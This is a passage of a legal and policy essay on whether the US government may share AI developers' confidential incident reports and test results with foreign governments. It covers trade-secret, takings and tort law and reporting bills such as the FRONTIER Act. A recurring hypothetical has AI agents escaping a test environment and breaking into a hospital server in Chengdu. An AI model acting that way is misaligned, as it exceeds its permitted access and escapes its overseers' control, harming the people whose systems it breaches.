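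MeriTalk describes the purposes of these agreements but not their confidentiality terms or legal form. The form matters because one type, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), has its own secrecy rule. A CRADA allows a federal laboratory to work with a company and share staff, equipment and results. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7), the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company. The rule has no exception for allies, emergencies or the national interest, so it is stricter than the Trade Secrets Act, which permits any disclosure that another law authorises. If the report on the Chengdu hospital had reached CAISI under a CRADA, an official could not easily rely on a vague statute about AI cooperation to forward it.

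Test results get weaker protection. The laboratory may keep the results of the joint research secret for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. That could protect a score produced by CAISI's own staff, which the hearing-aid ruling suggests might not be company information at all. But the statute only permits the laboratory to give this protection, so a developer would want the agreement to commit CAISI to it.

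The CAISI agreements may not be CRADAs. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, a label that can mean either binding contracts or statements of intent. NIST is familiar with CRADAs, having required them from the companies and universities that joined its AI safety consortium. If the testing agreements are not CRADAs, the developers can rely only on the wording of those agreements and the general secrecy laws.

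Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another way for developers to volunteer information. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The government may have access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. That access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements".

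That clause includes limits on use as well as on disclosure. If an agreement allowed officials to use a model only to assess American security risks, a developer could object that sharing the results with China was a different use, even if the Chinese government kept them secret. But the word "appropriate" leaves nearly everything to later negotiation. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned developers of this and advised them to scrutinise the terms before taking part. The order also provides that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a developer could not sue for a breach of the order itself and would need a separate agreement.

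The order also created a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws. A developer might submit the flaw its agents had found at the hospital. Ropes & Gray noted that a party to a lawsuit might later subpoena such data, and that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies only if the Act covers what they share.

The administration finished the framework for model access in early August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Conner asked whether the framework prevents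 the sharing of models with foreign governments.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. By 11 October the administration had withdrawn its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the British, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

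Trade-secret law did not prevent the sharing in that dispute, because the companies were giving the access, and the owner of a secret may share it with anyone, subject to export controls and similar laws. The White House objected, so officials were discouraging American companies from sharing models with a close ally in the same weeks that they were setting up an incident channel with China. The two positions are compatible, since an incident notice reveals much less than access to a model. But they suggest that a developer's consent might not be enough to get a transfer approved.

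### Information that the government can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President wide powers over private industry for national defence, including the power to demand information under section 705. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to require companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to include the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalised a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. A future president could bring the requirement back if Congress keeps renewing this part of the Act, which is temporary.

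A company that has to give information under section 705 can ask the government to treat it as confidential. Officials may not then publish or disclose it, and one who wilfully does so can go to prison for up to a year. But the President can end the secrecy by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defence, and the exception doesn't limit who may then receive it.

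The exception suits an urgent warning well. A president could determine that silence about the Chengdu intrusion risked a military confrontation, and a court would be very reluctant to disagree. The transfer would probably also comply with the Trade Secrets Act, since a statute would authorise it. A monthly exchange of capability scores has a weaker link to national defence, though a president could still argue that it prevents dangerous misjudgements.

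The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects information that companies submit when they apply for an export licence or file a report that the export rules require. This protection became an immediate concern for AI developers on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recounts the episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licence application for such a model could easily describe its capabilities, safeguards and customers.

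Under the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), the Commerce Department must withhold this information from public disclosure unless the Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The rule refers only to public disclosure, so it may not prohibit a confidential message to a foreign ministry. The Trade Secrets Act would still prohibit one, unless the Secretary's power to release information also authorises private transfers. The Secretary could argue that anyone who may publish a document may also show it to a single reader. A developer would reply that Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act partly to keep sensitive technology away from rival states, and can't have intended it to be used to supply them. The Secretary's reading fits the text better, but any Secretary would find it politically difficult to determine that sharing the information with China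 is in the national interest.

California and New York have passed their own reporting laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risk to trade secrets. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. The federal government could still pass a California report to the Chinese government, and federal law would govern that disclosure.

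SB 53 would not necessarily lead to a report about the hospital. It treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents in the Chengdu example broke into a server but, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody.

The California law also requires developers to publish documents about their safety practices. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the redacted material for five years and must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also allows redactions but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

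### What the federal bills would change

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a much broader federal bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The discussion draft would establish CAISI by statute and override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Information that companies share with CAISI for its ordinary work would be exempt from FOIA. CAISI could not make it public without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use it to regulate the activity it describes.

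This confidentiality clause does not mention foreign governments. It would not forbid a private message to a foreign ministry, because such a message does not make information public. But it wouldn't authorise the message either, so the official would again need to find the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires. Under the draft, CAISI would share best practices and coordinate on test environments with "allies and international partners". An official could argue that this implies a power to exchange company information with Britain or Japan. The argument is much weaker for China, because CAISI would also have to assess AI systems from foreign competitors and the security risks of adopting them.

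Under the draft's separate rules for incident reports, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and CAISI's director would have to limit access to "personnel with a specific need to know". "Personnel" would not naturally include a Chinese official, so this limit is the strongest obstacle to a transfer in the draft's confidentiality clauses. The draft has FOIA exemptions for CAISI's ordinary work and for audit reports, but its incident-reporting section has none, and the exemption for ordinary work doesn't clearly extend to reports submitted under a different section. CAISI might have to rely on Exemption 4 to keep incident reports from journalists, despite the doubts about whether an accident in testing is commercial information.

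CAISI's new statute, including the confidentiality clause, would also expire after three years. A training method might still be valuable then, and its developer would again have to rely on its agreement and the older laws. The draft has a separate section on international coalitions for AI standards, so the confidentiality clauses alone don't determine everything it would permit.

In July, the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cut the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after a developer has enough facts to believe one has occurred. Loss of control over a frontier model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so a developer would probably have to report the Chengdu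 break-in. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The FRONTIER Act would also restrict access to incident reports to personnel with a need to know. Each year the department would send Congress and the President a report on incidents that combines the companies' data, removes their identities, and omits anything that would compromise a trade secret. These provisions name several American recipients, including state attorneys general who opt in, but no foreign ones.

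LegiScan's *US HB9925* page listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees of serious incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

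Developers often object that competitors will read whatever disclosure laws force them to publish. xAI made that objection in court in December 2025, when it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Obernolte and Trahan address the objection by allowing redactions. The June draft only required a developer to keep the redacted passages of its public safety documents for five years, but the FRONTIER Act would require it to send the department an unredacted copy. That is sensible if the department is to check whether the redactions are honest. But the government would then hold the passages that competitors most want to read, and developers would have to trust every later administration with them.

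### What a developer can do about a broken promise

If a federal agency breaks a written promise of confidentiality, the developer can sue the United States for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. The developer must show that the agreement was a contract, meaning that both sides intended to be bound, each gave something in return, and the official who signed had authority to commit the government. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more likely than a memorandum of understanding, which might fail the first requirement, to qualify. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the court held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information while seeking bids from other companies.

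Proving the amount of the loss would be harder for an AI developer than it was for Spectrum, which could point to a competition for a particular contract. A developer whose test results went to a Chinese ministry would need evidence that a Chinese company had received and used them, and had taken business from the developer as a result. The Court of Federal Claims also could not normally prevent a transfer, because it has very limited power to order the government to act or to stop acting. A broken promise may also help a developer claim compensation under the Constitution for a taking.

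A developer that wants to stop a transfer should go to an ordinary federal court and rely on a statute instead of its contract. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a maker of navigation equipment tried to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The government argued that this was a contract dispute and belonged in the claims court. The D.C. Circuit let the case continue in the ordinary courts because the company's claim that the release was unlawful did not depend on its contracts. A developer with a CRADA would be in a strong position because it could cite a statute that forbids disclosure outright.

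That route may not be available for information that companies submit under the export rules. Congress excluded decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual judicial review of agency action. A developer could still argue that the Secretary had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers the Act grants, but those arguments rarely succeed.

A developer can also stop cooperating, which requires no legal action and might worry officials more than a lawsuit. CAISI cannot order a company to submit an unreleased model, and the June order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank and determined critic of the administration, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small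 group of partners at the government's request. These events don't prove that officials would punish a company for leaving the testing programme, but a developer considering it would surely take them into account.

### Would sharing abroad stop developers from reporting?

The main practical argument against sending company information to a rival state is that developers would stop volunteering it. If CAISI passed on one useful report, it might not receive the next ten. Even a developer that trusted CAISI's staff would have to consider what a foreign ministry might do with each document, and the easiest precaution would be to write less down.

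Aviation offers some support for this. The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting confidential safety reports in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over in 1976 and removed names before passing the reports on. It has since received more than two million. Pilots who report also get some protection from penalties, so confidentiality does not explain the whole increase in reporting. A pilot's fear of losing a licence is also different from a company's fear of helping a competitor.

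The nuclear industry is a closer comparison because its reports came from companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to investigate safety problems. It gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission didn't release them without permission. When a campaign group sued for the reports, the D.C. Circuit sided with the commission in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the decision that loosened the court's test for volunteered information. The commission had the legal power to demand the reports but preferred to receive them voluntarily.

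Supporters of sharing can reply that Congress could make reporting mandatory. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported in September that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The FRONTIER Act would instead require developers to report incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A developer could not then refuse to report an incident because it disliked the government's diplomacy.

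*Critical Mass* shows why that is only a partial answer. The court reasoned that if an agency discloses information companies volunteered, they may stop providing it, whereas disclosing information they were required to submit may lower the quality of what they submit later. The FRONTIER Act requires an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident is critical, and whether it involved internal use of the model, plus anything the department adds by regulation. A developer could give those facts in three sentences and leave out how the agents escaped, which is what CAISI would most need to know to prevent a repetition. The department could demand more detail, but it often couldn't tell what was missing without already knowing what had happened. The Act also would not cover incidents involving models trained with less computing power than the threshold, or CAISI's testing of unreleased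 models, which still depends on agreements.

Requiring the company's consent before any transfer abroad seems a better answer. If a developer can veto the transfer, it has little reason to withhold a report from its own government. OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to let Britain test their models before release, so they do not object to all foreign access. But Britain is an ally, and the companies could see exactly what they were giving it.

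A developer might refuse consent just when a warning is most urgent, especially if the incident is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit. Officials might also press for consent, and a company that depends on the government for export licences may not feel free to refuse. Developers could avoid some delay by agreeing in advance to the release of a few specified facts, such as the date of an incident and whether it was over.

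Combining the two is probably the most workable arrangement. Congress could require developers to report a short list of facts about serious incidents and authorise the government to send those facts abroad. Sending anything else would require the developer's consent. Developers would know before writing a report which parts might reach Beijing. They would still have some incentive to keep the mandatory part vague, but much less to do so in the part that only CAISI would read.

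## Would sharing a trade secret abroad be a taking that requires compensation?

The government might have to pay for a transfer afterwards even if no court would have stopped it. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets have counted as property for this purpose since 1984. A developer whose secret goes to a rival state would probably need to show that the government had explicitly promised secrecy and that the transfer reduced the developer's lead over competitors. No court has decided such a case. The few decisions on takings of trade secrets mostly concern pesticides, tobacco and medicines, and one case about AI training data is unfinished.

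### Monsanto and the three periods of pesticide law

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its safety. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. It kept the data under tight security because competitors could have used it. But Congress had allowed the EPA to consult one company's data when judging another company's application, and to release most of the health and safety data it held. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge ordered the EPA to stop using those powers.

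In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court first considered whether data could be property. Missouri law protected trade secrets, which share many features with other property. An owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and a bankrupt owner's creditors can claim it. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects such secrets.

Deciding when the government has taken a trade secret was harder. The Court relied on the company's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", roughly what a sensible company could have counted on when it paid for the research and handed over the results. Congress had rewritten the rules on pesticide data twice, so whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted each document.

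Before 22 October 1972, the pesticide statute prohibited officials from revealing formulas but did not mention health and safety data. Releasing this data was not a taking, because Monsanto had no promise of confidentiality to rely on and should have foreseen that the government might later decide that disclosure was in the public interest.

Between that date and 30 September 1978, a company could mark its trade secrets when it submitted them. The EPA could not then publish them, or use them to assess another company's product, without the owner's consent. The Court called this an explicit guarantee. If the EPA broke the guarantee by applying the later rules to the older data, it might have to pay compensation.

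The 1978 amendments set out how the EPA could use and disclose data that companies submitted. A company that submitted data after that accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its product. The Court found that this was not a taking, as long as the company knew the terms and the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Monsanto had argued that the Trade Secrets Act gave it reason to expect secrecy in the years before 1972. The Court disagreed, because the Act punishes only disclosures that the law doesn't authorise, and Congress might later authorise more. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, she thought that companies had good reason to expect secrecy because of the Act and the lack of any provision for publishing the data. Her view would help AI developers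 considerably. Under the majority's view, a developer that never received a specific promise can't base a claim for compensation on the Trade Secrets Act alone.

The Court also explained that the owner of a trade secret stands to lose its competitive edge. The EPA could therefore take a secret without publishing it, by using the data to approve a competitor's product, even though Monsanto could still use the data. But if publication revealed that a pesticide was dangerous and farmers stopped buying it, the lost sales would not count as a taking, because competitors would have learned nothing they could use. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim compensation for contracts it lost because customers heard that its agents had broken into a hospital in Chengdu.

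The US Supreme Court overturned the court order Monsanto had won. It held that judges should not block a lawful taking when the owner can sue the United States for compensation afterward, as the Tucker Act allows. The Court also rejected Monsanto's argument that the EPA was taking its property for the private benefit of competitors. Any conceivable public purpose was enough, and preventing a military misunderstanding with China would surely qualify.

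### Total loss, Penn Central and the tobacco recipes

The idea of reasonable expectations in *Monsanto* came from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court considered three factors: how much the refusal cost the owner, how far it interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit. The third factor is roughly whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls this factor's meaning "often mysterious".

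Under a separate rule, if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property, the government must normally pay without a court balancing factors. The Supreme Court set out this total-loss rule in 1992, in a case about a South Carolina man who could no longer build on two beachfront plots. It is unclear whether the rule applies to anything other than land.

The answer also depends heavily on what counts as the whole property. A training technique that every competitor has read may have lost all its value as a secret, yet it may be a small part of what its owner knows about training models. In *Penn Central* the Court considered the whole site, not just the airspace above the station. A developer would want the court to consider each secret separately, and *Monsanto* gives that approach some support, because the Court there looked at the data, not Monsanto's whole business.

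The best-known case to apply these tests to trade secrets is *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, struck down a Massachusetts tobacco law. The law required cigarette makers to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if officials found that publication could reduce risks to public health and the state's attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes. They had tried and failed to work out each other's by chemical analysis, but a ranked list of ingredients would have made working them out much easier.

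Three judges heard the case, and each took a different view. Judge Juan Torruella applied the three *Penn Central* factors and concluded that the law failed them. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002) summarises his reasoning that the health benefits were speculative and the loss of the secrets would be enormous. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but wrote separately that he saw no need to weigh all three factors, because under *Monsanto* a company's expectations about a guarded secret can settle the matter on their own. Musser explains that one of the two judges in the majority treated publication as a total loss, while the other would have kept that rule for land. Judge Kermit Lipez applied the same three factors as Torruella but dissented.

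The tobacco companies had complied with a similar Texas law without suing. Texas also collected ranked lists for each brand, but it kept them confidential if they were trade secrets, so the companies were objecting to the prospect of publication. A confidential transfer to a rival government falls somewhere between disclosure to Texas officials and publication, because the recipients are officials but their government has companies it wants to help.

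The First Circuit also upheld an injunction, which is hard to reconcile with *Monsanto*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) questioned whether courts can ever issue such an order under a constitutional clause that provides only for compensation. Musser attributes the decision to the Massachusetts law's lack of any mechanism for paying the companies. That reasoning would not help a developer block a federal transfer, because the Tucker Act already lets developers claim payment.

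### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the first AI developer to make this kind of argument in court, in its lawsuit over California's training-data law, AB 2013. The law applies to generative AI systems available to Californians. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), their developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering at least 12 topics. These include who owns the datasets or where they came from, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. The developer must also disclose any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data, and may give ranges for the size of datasets that keep changing.

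AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. The law sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

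xAI sued three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a brief summary that it considered harmless, but it argued that the law required more. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. It argued that a model trained on sources its competitors lack can answer in ways theirs can't, so competitors could use a list of those sources to catch up. It claimed that the law was a taking both automatically and under the *Penn Central* test, that it was too vague, and that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

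Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI faced a real threat of enforcement and could bring the case. On the takings claim, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but, PPC Land reports, found that xAI had written mostly about AI developers in general. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them distinctively, and it had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. Courts in the western states require a company to describe its secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but the company had to show that it was likely to win. He thought the record on vagueness was too thin.

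A developer suing over a transfer to Beijing would find it easier to identify the secret, because it could point to a particular report and ask the judge to read it under seal. It would still have to show which parts its competitors didn't already know. Sokhansanj noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own AB 2013 summaries without suing, which made it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy anything valuable. A developer would face the same difficulty if it objected to sharing a kind of information that its main competitors routinely publish.

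xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of 28 November. The trial court has paused its own proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

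The judges may say little about takings, because they only have to decide whether to block the law temporarily and the argument has centred on speech. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state defends the summaries as ordinary commercial speech. A supporting brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) deals only with the First Amendment. A ruling on speech would have little effect on a confidential transfer, because the government would be sending a document it already had, without making the developer say anything.

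### Does a secret survive once a rival state knows it?

As amended in 1978, the pesticide statute in *Monsanto* opened most safety data to the public but barred the EPA from giving that data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. That provision concerned companies, and neither it nor the Court's decision settled what happens when a foreign government receives the data.

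A trade secret can legally survive the transfer if the Chinese ministry has promised confidentiality. The developer could still sue an employee who took the secret to a competitor in California. If the ministry has made no such promise, that employee would argue that the information was no longer secret. The developer could reply that its competitors still didn't know the information and that it had never agreed to the transfer.

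The developer doesn't need to prove that the information is no longer secret. The EPA could have taken Monsanto's data just by using it to help a competitor, without showing it to anyone. A Chinese ministry could do something similar if it read how an American model had escaped its test environment and quietly advised Chinese laboratories which methods to try. But the American agency itself would have given Monsanto's competitors the advantage, whereas here a foreign government would do it, probably in breach of a promise to the United States.

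That difference could defeat the claim. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, generally asks whether the owner's loss was the direct, natural or probable result of the government's action. In 1985 it refused compensation to the owners of a coffee plantation that El Salvador had seized, although they argued that the United States had pressed for the land reform that led to the seizure. The Justice Department would argue that a leak in Beijing was China's act.

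The Justice Department would struggle to argue that a leak to the companies involved in copying American models was improbable, because US agencies have said publicly that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. A leak to one Chinese company would leave the secret partly intact, since other competitors would still not know it. But if that company were the developer's main competitor, the secret might lose most of its value.

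The developer might also lose if the transfer was illegal, because compensation for a taking is normally available only when the government's action was authorised. In 2024, however, the Federal Circuit let landlords proceed with a claim for compensation over the federal ban on evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the Supreme Court had found that the agency probably lacked the power to impose the ban. The Federal Circuit indicated that it would have decided differently if officials had violated an explicit prohibition from Congress, and the Trade Secrets Act is arguably such a prohibition.

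If the transfer took place during a crisis, the government would have another defence. In 1952 the Supreme Court decided that the government owed nothing to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had blown up to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A judge might extend that ruling to a warning sent within hours of an intrusion, but would be unlikely to extend it to a monthly exchange of test scores. Diplomacy alone is a weaker defence. In *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian hostage case, the Court let the American companies seek compensation in the claims court if the suspension of their lawsuits amounted to a taking. Justice Lewis Powell added that the government should pay when it uses a few people's legal claims as "bargaining chips" in foreign policy.

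All of this assumes a promise like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. A cooperative research agreement with a statutory ban on disclosure is much closer to that promise than a vague memorandum is. The date of submission also matters, because a developer that gave CAISI a report in 2025 had no reason to expect it to reach Beijing. Since September 2026 every developer has known that the two governments plan to exchange incident information, and the U.S. government could argue that any developer who still reports without demanding a written promise has accepted the risk.

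### What would the government owe?

Courts usually set compensation at the market value of what the owner lost on the day of the taking, regardless of what the recipient gained. For a trade secret, that means estimating what a well-informed buyer would have paid before and after the transfer. Suppose a developer has found a cheaper way to train its agents, and an official sends the Chinese government an incident report that describes the method. If competitors would otherwise have needed 12 months to discover it, and each month of lead is worth $50 million in profit, the secret was worth about $600 million before the transfer.

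There is perhaps a 20% chance that the method reaches Chinese companies. They would need four months to put it to use, so the developer would lose eight of its 12 months. Its expected loss is the chance of leakage multiplied by the months lost and the value of each month:

0.20 × 8 × $50 million = $80 million

Ignoring interest and the discount a nervous buyer would demand, a buyer who knew about the transfer would therefore pay about $520 million for the secret instead of $600 million. Under the *Penn Central* test, a claim based on a 13% loss looks weak, since the Supreme Court has denied compensation for land-use rules that reduced a property's value by three-quarters. But in *Monsanto* a broken guarantee outweighed the other factors. If the developer had a guarantee as explicit as Monsanto's, it could plausibly claim the $80 million.

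A court might instead decide that nothing had been taken until the secret reached a competitor. In that case the developer would receive nothing if the Chinese government kept its promise, and $400 million if the secret leaked and the developer could prove it. A leak would be hard to prove, because a Chinese company could say it had discovered the method independently. If the developer could prove only one leak in four, its claim would be worth 0.20 × 0.25 × $400 million, or $20 million, on the day of the transfer. It would bear the remaining $60 million of its expected loss.

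These figures depend heavily on the chance of leakage, which nobody can estimate well. The expected loss is $20 million at a 5% chance and $240 million at 60%. The government has more control over what it sends. If the official deleted the training method and the rest of the report would save a competitor only two weeks, the expected loss at a 20% chance of leakage would fall to about $5 million.

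If the developer wins, taxpayers bear the loss, because a permanent federal fund for court judgments normally pays the compensation. The agency that sent the report would usually pay nothing from its own budget, so the risk of a judgment may not make its officials much more careful. The developer's shareholders bear the loss if its claim fails or it never learns about the transfer.

### Suing over an unlawful disclosure

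A developer whose takings claim fails because the transfer was unlawful may be able to sue for a tort, a civil wrong such as theft of a trade secret. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the United States for many torts that its employees commit at work, but it has an exception for discretionary functions, which protects officials' judgements about policy. The Justice Department would describe a decision to warn another nuclear power as such a judgement.

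The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar defence in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005). Jerome Stevens had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it made a thyroid medicine. After approving the drug, the FDA posted some of those trade secrets on its website. The company sued for misappropriation and breach of confidence, and the trial judge dismissed those claims. The appeals court revived them because federal law, including the Trade Secrets Act, prohibited the disclosure, and an official has no discretion to do what the law forbids. The court did not decide whether the company should win.

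So the same statute that may weaken a takings claim can support a tort claim. An official who sent the Chengdu report without authority from a statute, treaty or other law would be in much the same position as the FDA. If a statute did authorise the transfer, the discretionary-function exception would probably apply and the developer would have to argue a taking. A careful lawyer would plead both claims, although they belong in different courts and the rules on suing in two courts at once are strict.

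The Federal Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exclusion applies whenever the injury happens abroad, even if American officials planned the act in the United States. If a ministry in Beijing passed a method to a company in Hangzhou, the Justice Department would argue that the injury happened in China. The developer would reply that it lost its money in San Francisco. This exclusion might well be the biggest obstacle to a tort claim. *Jerome Stevens* doesn't help with it, because the FDA posted that company's secrets on an American website, for American competitors to read.

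### How a government could reduce the cost

Takings law can require the government to pay compensation for otherwise lawful sharing, but it does not forbid the sharing. Unless Congress has closed off claims for compensation, a judge will not stop an authorised transfer just because it would be a taking. The government may owe nothing for reports that companies submit under clear terms. Prohibitions on sharing come instead from the Trade Secrets Act and from promises with statutory force.

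The simplest way for the government to reduce the compensation it might owe is to tell developers, before they submit anything, which facts it may send abroad and to whom. Musser recommends this approach for laws that require disclosure to the public, and the reasoning in *Monsanto* seems to apply equally to disclosure to foreign governments. This works only for information submitted after the notice. If Congress authorised exchanges with China in 2027, the government could still owe compensation for sharing reports that developers had submitted in 2026 under a guarantee of secrecy. It could exclude those older reports or ask for the developers' consent.

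Congress could also send disputes about value to arbitration. Under the pesticide law, a company that relied on another's data had to offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two disagreed. The US Supreme Court required companies to use that process before seeking compensation from the government. Musser argues that such a process makes it unlikely that a court would strike down a whole statute or question the arbitrator's figure. For transfers abroad, Congress would have to provide the money itself, because a Chinese company would not compensate an American developer for a method it denies having received. Congress has already written special compensation rules for chemical weapons inspections.

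Arbitrators could also decide claims faster than a court and in private. But they would need evidence about the secret, and probably intelligence about what Chinese companies had learned, which the government might refuse to show to the developer. A fixed payment for each category of information would require less of this evidence, but it would overpay some developers and underpay others.

It is much less certain how far the government can require companies to give up secrecy to get a licence. Musser reports that some scholars think a developer has no claim if the statute never promised confidentiality. Others argue that the government cannot make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. The First Circuit's lead opinion in the tobacco case took the second view, because Massachusetts had offered the companies only permission to keep selling a legal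 product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could trade for part of a farmer's crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards.

Advanced AI models are probably closer to pesticides than to raisins. A court would be more likely to accept a licence condition that lets the government share facts about a dangerous malfunction than one that lets it share a training method, because the facts relate to the hazard that justifies the licence. The government's argument would be stronger still for an export licence, which no company has a right to receive. But the United States does not require a licence to train or sell an AI model at home, and the FRONTIER Act would only impose a duty to report. If that duty covered trade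 secrets and the government could send them to China, developers would have a serious argument that they had received nothing in return.

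## How do regulators already share company secrets with foreign authorities?

Regulators in several other industries routinely send company secrets abroad, because legislators have set out when they may do so. They act under sharing provisions, which are clauses in statutes or treaties that permit or require a government to give confidential company information to a foreign authority. Some of these provisions exclude China by definition. Others require a promise of secrecy, which China could give, and under at least two of them Chinese officials can already receive confidential information about Western companies.

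### The European AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once it has served its purpose, which limits what they could later send abroad.

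Paragraph 5 of the article lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and respects relevant international agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". The paragraph does not limit recipients to allies or mention company consent. As worded, it would allow the Commission to send an American developer's incident report to a Chinese regulator over the developer's objection. The US government could protest, but the Trade Secrets Act does not bind European officials.

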